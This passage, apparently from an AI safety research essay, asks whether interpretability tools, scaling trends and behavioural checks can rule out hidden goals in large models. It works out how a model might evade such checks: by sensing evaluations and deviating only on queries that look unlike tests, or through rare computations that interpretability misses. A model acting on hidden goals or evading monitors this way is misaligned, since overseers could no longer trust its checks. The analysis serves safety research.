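The most recent coverage figures for frontier models come from a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic explains in its announcement, *natural language autoencoders*, that it relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

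According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions explain 60% to 80% of the variance at frontier scale. That is close to the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet two years earlier, although the explanation then was a list of active latents, which is very different from a written description. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

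There is also some causal evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment with the couplet that ends in "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The paper also notes that the method reads the network at only one depth, so it doesn't cover anything encoded elsewhere.

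A description that is good enough for reconstruction can still be wrong in its details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor model could pick out the right description of a conversation. The model chose the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one to four false claims added, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. An inspector looking for a hidden goal would face the second kind of choice, because "the network is estimating the risk" and "the network is understating the risk" differ by one claim.

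More training does not obviously help. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the rate of verifiably false claims does not fall during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details, and proposed a different training signal that limits this increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but some later got worse. Because the tool is trained to increase variance explained, that measure could keep rising while the tool became less useful to an auditor.

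Sparse autoencoders for smaller open models now have higher scores. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports values above 0.7 at every layer and above 0.8 at most layers, in models that include Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. These scores are shares of the activity's squared length rather than its variance, so reproducing the average activity raises them. If the average accounted for half the squared length and the autoencoder reproduced it perfectly, a score of 0.8 would correspond to only 60% of the variance. The calculation also leaves out a few tokens with extremely large activity, which the autoencoders reconstruct badly.

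Published figures for the share that interpretability tools explain have stayed at roughly 60% to 80% as models have grown. The tools, layers and definitions also changed, so these figures don't establish a trend.

### A steady percentage and a rare goal

Even if tools explained the same percentage of every network, the unexplained part would grow with the network. If they always missed 20%, they would miss 200 million parameters in a billion-parameter model, or about 155 times the size of the Sokoban network. In a trillion-parameter model, they would miss about 155,000 times that network's size. These comparisons are rough because variance doesn't convert neatly into parameters. But the absolute size of the unexplained part limits how complicated an undetected mechanism can be, so larger models could contain more complicated ones.

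Variance explained also gives very little weight to rare computations. Suppose a goal-directed computation runs on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. It contributes about one ten-millionth of the total variance, so a tool that missed only this computation would still explain 99.99999% of the variance.

The same arithmetic applies to whole populations of concepts. In the simplest version of the model by Michaud and colleagues, no concepts are curved and an autoencoder learns them in order of frequency. Suppose there are 100 million concepts, the $i$th is active at a rate proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, and each contributes equally when active. The million most common concepts would then account for 99.93% of the activity, so an autoencoder that learned only those would cover nearly all the activity but miss 99% of the concepts. To find a concept a thousand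 times rarer than the rarest one it had learned, it would need a hundred times as many latents. Templeton and colleagues observed a relationship of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, where rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders to get their own latents.

A goal computation can occur often and still account for little of the variance in a model's activity. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that looked for directions in a model's activity by their effect on the words it would later produce. When the model was representing a concept, activity along a few of these directions accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing that activity with the corresponding activity for another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remaining 93% or so was replaced. The study used proprietary models,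 and nobody appears to have replicated it. A direction can also have high variance but almost no effect on a model's output. An earlier study found an autoencoder that used 593 latents for one such direction, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two.

A latent with the right label can also fail to activate when its concept is present. The sparsity penalty causes this when one concept always accompanies another. For instance, the word "short" always begins with S. Activating a latent for each concept incurs a larger penalty than activating a single latent for "short" whose direction includes a little of "begins with S". The reconstruction is equally good, but the "begins with S" latent no longer activates on "short". Researchers found this in a small Gemma model. In a wider set of tests on first letters, average rates of this failure reached about 35% and increased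 with the width of the autoencoder, so changes that improve variance explained can make individual latents less reliable. An inspector who monitored a latent for "understating a risk" could miss a consistent kind of understatement that has its own latent.

For these reasons, the share of variance explained can't be used as the coverage $c$ in the miss-rate formula. The two would be equal only if a hidden goal's mechanism were spread over the network's activity in proportion to variance, and the mechanism of a rarely active goal would not be.

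### Circuits in models of different sizes

Latents describe what a network represents. Researchers explain what it does by tracing circuits, which are sets of components that work together on a task. Coverage is lower for circuits than for latents. Shi and colleagues report two results from Anthropic. In an 18-layer model, 61% of the influence running from input to output, weighted by strength, passed only through components the tool had explained. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tracing method's developers estimated that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

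Few studies compare circuits across model sizes. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether methods from small models worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), the standard techniques still located the components involved, but the researchers only partly understood what those components represented. A check for hidden goals requires understanding the components as well as locating them.

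Venkatesh challenges the assumption that circuits spread out as models grow. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the models had to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". In the other two, they had to continue a repeated random sequence and recall facts. For each model, he disabled attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, until performance fell by 80%.

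| Model | Parameters | Heads disabled: recipient | Heads disabled: repeated sequence | Heads disabled: shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In this table, model family clearly matters more than size. Venkatesh attributes the difference to attention design. In Pythia, every attention head has its own key and value computations, which determine what information the head can pick up and pass on. In Qwen2.5, several heads share these computations, so disabling one affects the whole group. Most deployed frontier models use some form of sharing, and he concludes that these models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

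The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and method, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and only a matched pair of models could isolate the effect of attention design. The results also depend on the questions, since Pythia-6.9B needed 4 disabled heads instead of 93 on the facts that each model knew individually. The paper is inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model, which needed 8 disabled heads for factual recall according to the text and 1 according to the results table.

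It is also unclear what the single Qwen head does. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both the recipient task and factual recall. A head that early might prepare information for many later computations. Disabling it would then stop the model from recalling facts even if the recall happened elsewhere. Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in a middle layer, doesn't rule this out.

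The study undermines a simple rule that circuits become more diffuse as models grow, but a safety case can't assume the opposite either. Venkatesh notes that nobody knows whether circuits for deception or goal-directed reasoning would be as concentrated. The study also covers only models up to 7 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

### Moving findings from small models to large ones

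If interpretability tools struggle with large models, researchers might study a small relative instead and transfer what they learn. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the interpretability company Martian, argue in *Position* that governments should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a smaller "analog" model too. The analog would have the same training data and objectives and between 0.5% and 5% of the parameters. The laboratory would also train the analog to imitate the frontier model's outputs, which is called distillation. Outside researchers could then study the analog without access to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

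The case for extrapolating from small models rests on the claim that findings from them reliably transfer to much larger ones. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) studied models with a planted backdoor, a harmful response to a particular trigger. They found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained a small network to translate it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The translated vector reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%, almost as well as vectors found in the larger models themselves. Lee and colleagues (2025) moved vectors for seven behaviours from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and their results were also close to those of vectors found in the larger model.

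These results are useful, but the larger models were only about 3 to 8 times the size of the smaller ones. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of an analog with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters. The frontier model for the 8-billion-parameter analog in the cost estimate would have between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Lee and colleagues compared models across a wider range, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the geometry of their token embeddings was very similar. But embeddings represent individual tokens where they enter and leave the network, and a goal would depend on the computation in between.

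Upadhyay and colleagues also appeal to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), the idea that networks of different sizes and designs converge on a shared way of representing the world. If so, a direction in one model should have a counterpart in another. But the hypothesis is that models converge as they scale up, so two large models may have very similar representations while a much smaller one still differs from both.

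The larger difficulty is that every successful transfer involved something both models had. The backdoor was already present in the larger models, and the other behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, are common in models of all these sizes. A simple model shows why success here says little about anything that only the larger network has. Write the larger model's activity as

$$h_L = A z + B w$$

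where $z$ stands for the concepts that both models represent and $w$ for those that only the larger one does. A researcher records both models' activity on the same texts and fits a translation from the smaller to the larger. If $w$ is unrelated to anything in the smaller model, the best possible translation recovers $Az$ and omits $Bw$ entirely. If $Bw$ makes up 1% of the variance, the translation can still be 99% accurate. Nor could the researcher find a steering vector for $w$ in the smaller model, since it has no direction that corresponds to $w$.

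A tool from a small model might recognise every concept in a larger model's plan to understate a risk and still miss the plan. New concepts in large models may often be refinements or combinations of old ones, and Upadhyay and colleagues cite work that found thousands of shared features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The plan would presumably involve ordinary concepts such as the risk, the user and the user's likely reaction, but an honest predictor would use the same concepts to estimate the harm from its answer. The difference is in how the network combines them, and the larger model might be the only one able to combine them in the harmful way.

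Distillation might help, because an analog that imitates the frontier model's outputs could pick up some traces of that model's goals. But it could only imitate behaviour that appears in the outputs used for distillation, and a goal that affects one answer in a million would hardly appear there. The proposal also allows laboratories to release the analog one to three months after deployment, which is too late to inform the decision to deploy the frontier model unless the laboratory ran the same tests privately beforehand.

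Upadhyay and Oozeer also contributed to the later survey by Barez and colleagues, which warns of a widening gap in understanding. The two positions are compatible if analog models serve mainly to develop and debug tools. To support a claim about the frontier model's goals, researchers would have to show that a tool built on the small model detects something the large model can do and the small one cannot. None of the transfer experiments tested this.

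## Trends and sudden changes across model sizes

Researchers can measure a property at several model sizes and extend the curve, instead of applying a tool from a small model to a large one. A safety case might then argue that hidden goals were absent at every size tested and that the trend gives no reason to expect them at the next. This argument works only if properties related to goals change steadily with size. Researchers have measured three such properties in language models: evaluation awareness, goal-directedness and the coherence of preferences.

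### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal signal that someone is testing it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for it with linear probes in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They ran 203 contrasting prompts through each model and calculated one direction per layer, the difference between the model's average activity on the testing and deployment versions. They then measured how far the model's activity pointed in that direction on 400 other prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use.

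The score for a layer is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues kept the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. They reported that this distance followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \propto N^{k}$$

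They concluded that developers could forecast evaluation awareness in larger models, but they did not give a value for $k$ or a measure of how well the law fits. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law can't continue indefinitely.

There was little data to support such a forecast. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but they name only ten from the four families in their main analysis: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. A power law passes exactly through any two points, so only the Gemma 3 results provide a test of the law within a family, and the layer-by-layer results for the largest Gemma 3 model differed from those for the other sizes. The signal also varied with prompt format at a fixed model size. GPT-OSS-20B gave a much stronger signal with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

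Chaudhary and colleagues also left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis. They cited its unusual pattern across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used almost the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

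| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
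| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As model size increases, the signal rises and falls in Qwen 2.5 and declines in Gemma 2. Manek gives no error bars, but with 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.03, so the drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen is probably real, while the difference between 14 and 32 billion could easily be noise. He also chose the best layer using the same prompts he scored, which somewhat inflates every figure.

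The choice of model sizes can reverse the apparent trend. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen models, the larger model has the stronger signal in seven and the weaker signal in eight. A power law fitted to the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models predicts an AUROC of 0.86 at 32 billion, while one fitted to the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models predicts 0.59. The measured value was 0.73.

The choice of model families matters as much. Manek's results show that the law is not universal, but the two studies' main analyses share no models, so the results don't show that Chaudhary and colleagues were wrong about Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1. Contamination is also a weaker reason for excluding Qwen than it first appears, because the reports of contamination concerned mathematics benchmarks. When Manek gave each model the first 60% of a prompt from the awareness test and compared its continuation with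 the real one, Qwen reproduced the original text no better than the other families did. He grants that Qwen could still have absorbed general discussion of AI testing.

Manek instead emphasises that the best layer moves from near the end of the network to near the beginning as models grow. A monitor tuned on the final layers of a small Qwen model would therefore read the wrong layers in a large one. He suggests that larger models may represent the whole context earlier and more abstractly. A simpler possibility is that the prompts from tests just use different words from the other prompts. On his definition of depth, the best layer of the 14-billion-parameter model is the first of 48, and he recorded activity before that layer's attention step. At that point the network hasn't combined information across words, so the probe can respond only to vocabulary. The figure for this model may therefore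 be weak evidence of whether it recognises a test.

### What the signal does to a behavioural check

A network with a hidden goal could pass a behavioural check without recognising tests reliably, by deviating only on the queries that looked least like tests.

Suppose it deviates on a fraction $q$ of deployment queries chosen in this way. Let $A$ be the AUROC of its internal signal, and assume that the signal follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for deployment. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the earlier miss rate of $(1-q)^N$ for $N$ test queries becomes

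$$m = \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)\right]^{N}$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $N = 2{,}000$, a network that can't distinguish the two kinds of query has $A = 0.5$ and a miss rate of 0.14, as before. At the largest Gemma 2 model's $A$ of 0.586, the miss rate is about 0.51. At the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's 0.792, only about one test query in 90,000 would trigger a deviation, and the miss rate would be 0.98. Even the weakest signal in the table would make the check much less reliable, so a downward trend is less reassuring than it looks.

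This calculation assumes that the network uses the signal, but probes show only that researchers can read it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best probe score in its family but did slightly worse than chance when Manek asked it to classify the prompts. Neither study tested whether a stronger signal made a model behave differently during tests.

Chaudhary and colleagues studied only models with instruction tuning, further training that makes a language model follow requests. The Scientist AI's predictor wouldn't have this training, but it would learn from documents about AI evaluation and could learn to recognise tests from them. Even an honest predictor could then give different answers in testing and in deployment. For example, if the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and the wording suggests that nobody will receive the answer, a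 low estimate is correct. To make a fair comparison, researchers would need to specify the same circumstances in testing and in deployment.

### Goal-directedness relative to capability

A more capable model usually gets more done, which can make it look more goal-directed even if it tries no harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

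$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

$R$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_0$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_c$ is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Random choice gives an average height of 15 centimetres. If a model could reach 17.5 centimetres given its measuring skill but reaches only 17, its goal-directedness is 0.8.

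Everitt and colleagues estimated $R_c$ by testing each component skill separately and simulating a model that used those skills fully. Block-height measurements were noisy, so doing the task well meant measuring each block several times. All eight models measured less often when finding the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements but did not take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Most models weren't fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

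The ranking of models was fairly similar across tasks and did not simply follow ability. GPT-4o, for instance, was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks but had no advantage when this was part of a longer task. The study doesn't show a trend with size, because the models came from three companies and differed in many other ways. The models are also old by current standards, and the study measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not of hidden goals.

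The ratio could still be useful for a predictor if researchers replaced the random baseline with honest forecasting. In the earlier example of a number that moves left or right according to the published forecast, giving a right step a probability of 1/2 produces no drift, and giving it 3/4 produces the largest possible drift, half a step per tick. A predictor that forecast 0.6 would produce a drift of 0.2 steps per tick, so it would use 40% of its power to steer.

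Raw steering is a poor quantity to extrapolate because it can grow with capability even when the propensity to steer stays constant. Suppose researchers can measure a shift in an outcome's probability to within 0.01. If a small predictor could shift the probability by at most 0.02, it could use half of that power and researchers might still measure zero. A larger predictor with the same propensity that could shift the probability by 0.5 would shift it by 0.25. Dividing the shift by the predictor's capability removes this growth in principle, but the ratio is least precise for the small predictors on which the extrapolation depends.

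### Preferences that become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report a trend that is easier to read as the gradual appearance of goals. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

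$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

If this formula predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, the model's preferences behave like a single ranking. The fit improved with capability, which the researchers mostly measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% of triples for random choices. The largest models also picked their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense, and they found some disturbing ones. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

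Later results weaken this interpretation. The original prompts required an answer of A or B, which can make indifference or uncertainty look like a ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could choose a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that, across 24 models, between 48% and 100% of stated preferences were neutral when the prompt allowed it.

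Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one; choosing it less often is a reversal. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with reasoning switched off, the share of comparisons with no reversal was 25% for the smallest model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. With reasoning on, the figures were 58%, 74% and 59%.

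These figures don't support a steady rise with size, but they also depend on how the test is scored. One reversal anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, about an 8% chance of one at each of the six steps between versions would be enough to produce the overall average of 59.5%. Ties count as successes, so a model that rejected every version would score 100%. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score and whose choices changed little from one version to the next.

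Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences motivate anything. They reproduced the coherent rankings in seven instruction-tuned models, with utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks in which the best entry would win funding for some outcome. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect extra effort. The preferences may affect other behaviour, but these results count against treating a coherent ranking as a goal.

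The trend is even harder to apply to a predictor without assistant training. Ajayi and colleagues tested one such base model, and only 10% of its comparisons were free of reversals, against 79.5% for its tuned version. They scored the base model by its probabilities, which rarely tie, so tiny dips probably caused many of its failures. Overall, its choices followed the intended direction very well. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the coherence comes from assistant training.

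Greater coherence would also be expected of an honest predictor. One of the properties that Mazeika and colleagues found to strengthen with capability is that the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its possible results. Probabilities of harm obey the same rule. If a plan leads to outcome $o$ with probability $p_o$, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) = \sum_o p_o\,P(\text{harm} \mid o)$$

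A predictor that became more accurate would follow this rule more closely whether or not it had a goal. Its estimates would also put possible outcomes in a consistent order, from least to most harmful. Researchers who fitted utilities to those estimates could report an emerging value system when the predictor had only become better at estimating probabilities.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

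A reliable trend in small models would not rule out a sudden change in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that seem absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly as models grow. If dangerous abilities behaved this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) dispute the claims in this literature that the transitions are sharp and that nobody can foresee the scale at which they occur. They argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get $L$ steps right and succeeds at each with probability $p$. If only a fully correct answer counts, its score is $p^L$.

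| Success at each step | Score for 10 steps | Score for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in ability in the 30-step column, especially if the test has only a hundred questions, which is too few to measure a score of 0.1%. A metric that gives partial credit would show the improvement much earlier.

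This advice is useful for testing a predictor, because its output is already a probability and is easy to score continuously. But sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If a plan to manipulate someone needs 30 successful steps, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% raises the plan's chance of working from 4% to 74%. Researchers can use a continuous metric to foresee this jump only if they know which steps to measure, and for a hidden goal they may not.

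Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note that some abilities still appeared suddenly in Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis, and they propose a different explanation for many sudden changes.

### Variation between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

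At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks succeeding and others largely failing. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But a researcher with only one run per size would think the ability appeared suddenly if the runs happened to move from the failing cluster to the successful one, or that it changed smoothly if they stayed in one cluster.

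To check whether the clusters were an artefact of exact scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted digit, which changes continuously. The clusters remained. They found similar clusters in language models with 0.5 billion parameters after they reset the last layer and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some of these runs never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, but all the runs with 1.5 billion parameters learned to.

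Their grammar experiment is the closest to the problem of hidden goals. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well, the correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. With three layers, most networks followed neither rule consistently and scored about 70% on sentences where the rules differed. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule, and chance determined which rule a network learned. Two predictors could differ in the same way if their training data did not distinguish honest forecasting from forecasting with a purpose. The ban on rewarding predictions for their consequences removes one reason for training to favor the second, but it can't guarantee that every training run produces the first.

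A single run therefore provides little evidence about $h(s)$, the probability that training produces a hidden goal. Researchers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if $h(s)$ were 5%, and 299 runs if it were 1%. This many runs is practical only for small networks, but repeated runs could still provide an early warning, because in the addition task a few runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed.

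Seed variation also complicates the evidence on evaluation awareness. Each Qwen model in Manek's data came from a single training run, so the dip at 7 billion parameters could be due to that run rather than the model's size.

### How average loss can hide a new computation

Developers can predict a language model's average loss quite accurately from its size and training. The loss can fall smoothly even when individual computations appear abruptly, because it averages over a very large number of tasks.

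Suppose a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and the $i$th skill matters on a share of the data proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. Each skill is either absent or fully learned. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-1.5} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This curve is smooth, even though each skill appears in a single jump. Learning the millionth skill removes only about one two-millionth of the remaining loss, so a developer who watched the average loss would see nothing unusual, whether that skill was conjugating a rare verb or choosing answers for their effects.

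Zhao and colleagues observed the same contrast in their retrained language models. Training loss across the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, while loss on the multiple-choice questions split into separate clusters. In the addition task, one-layer networks had perfect accuracy on numbers of the length they had trained on, but none could add longer ones. Accuracy on the trained length therefore couldn't show which networks had learned the general procedure.

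A rarely active goal would barely affect a predictor's average loss, which weakens the argument that the predictor becomes safe as that loss falls.

### A threshold just above the largest model tested

The addition networks have a real threshold in depth. When Zhao and colleagues kept the width at eight heads per layer and varied the depth, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. A researcher could have trained 200 networks with one layer and 200 with two, seen them all fail, and reasonably predicted failure at three. More seeds could not have revealed the ability, because the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn it.

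To steer people, a predictor must first predict how readers would respond to each possible answer, then use those predictions to choose its answer. Suppose a network needs at least 10 billion parameters to do both, and 30% of training runs above that size learn to steer people. Suppose also that researchers train 20 predictors at each of four sizes, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their check never misses a hidden goal at these sizes, and it finds none in any of the 80 predictors.

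If $h$ were the same at every size, 80 clean results would put it below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The developer adopts that figure and trains one predictor with 12 billion parameters, for which $h$ is really 0.3. Suppose the larger network is also better at recognising tests, so the check now misses half of hidden goals. After another clean result, the developer calculates

$$\frac{0.037 \times 0.5}{0.037 \times 0.5 + 0.963} \approx 0.019$$

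The correct probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

The risk is about nine times what the developer believes. Training a thousand predictors at each of the smaller sizes would only tighten the mistaken bound. Holding out the 8-billion-parameter models to test the forecast wouldn't reveal the error either, because the forecast is correct at that size.

Measuring the two component computations separately might give some warning. The 8-billion-parameter predictors may already estimate readers' responses well, since honestly forecasting an answer's consequences requires the same skill. If so, the developer would learn that only the second computation was missing, but not how much larger a network had to be to acquire it. Similarly, knowing that the Qwen-3 models planned one word ahead was not enough to predict when they would plan a whole line.

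Researchers could also deliberately train small networks to steer. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a task could make an ability appear at smaller scales than it would without fine-tuning. If direct training can make an 8-billion-parameter predictor steer, a network of that size has enough capacity to do so, and finding no steering after ordinary training is evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce it. If direct training fails, the network may be too small to steer at all, in which case the absence of steering would not be evidence about a larger network.

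## More computation at the time of answering

Test-time computation can change how a fixed network behaves. The Sokoban network, for example, solved more levels after a wait. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says the computation budget can consist of samples, reasoning steps, search depth or tool calls. The miss rate measured for a check at one budget may not apply at another.

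With a larger budget, the Scientist AI's Explainer could write longer chains of statements or sample many sets of statements for the predictor to average over. The code around the predictor could also generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts consensus among samples and verification of samples in one category, parallel scaling. But a safety case has to separate averaging from selection, because selection can promote a rare output that averaging would dilute.

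### Averaging over explanations

Suppose the Explainer proposes a single latent statement $z$. By the law of total probability,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_n(z \mid x)\,P_n(y \mid x, z) + P_n(\neg z \mid x)\,P_n(y \mid x, \neg z)$$

This holds for any $z$, so if the predictor matched the posterior exactly, the Explainer's choice of statements would not affect the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a computational aid and not an independent source of truth. A real predictor's answers are not perfectly consistent with each other, so different statements lead to different estimates.

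If these estimates have an average error $b$ and a standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error after averaging $K$ independent ones is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Averaging removes the scatter and leaves the bias. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly splits model errors into bias and variance to measure how incoherent they are. A hidden goal that consistently understated a risk would contribute to $b$, so it would survive averaging but might become easier to detect. With $b = 0.02$ and $s = 0.2$, you can learn almost nothing about the bias from a single estimate. The average of 10,000 estimates has a standard error of 0.002, a tenth of the bias, so the bias would be obvious to anyone who knew the right answer.

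Averaging many estimates largely cancels their random errors, but picking the lowest turns those errors into a systematic one, even if no proposal is designed to mislead. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 5%, and each proposal's estimate has a random error in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the log-odds from 1,000 proposals would give almost exactly 5%, while keeping the lowest estimate would typically give about 0.2%.

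The Scientist AI design allows some selection by the scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the predictor. The scaffold may rank candidate outputs on safety grounds and choose among several forecasts that would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for these choices, which makes the selection visible, but the predictor still supplies the probabilities behind the scores.

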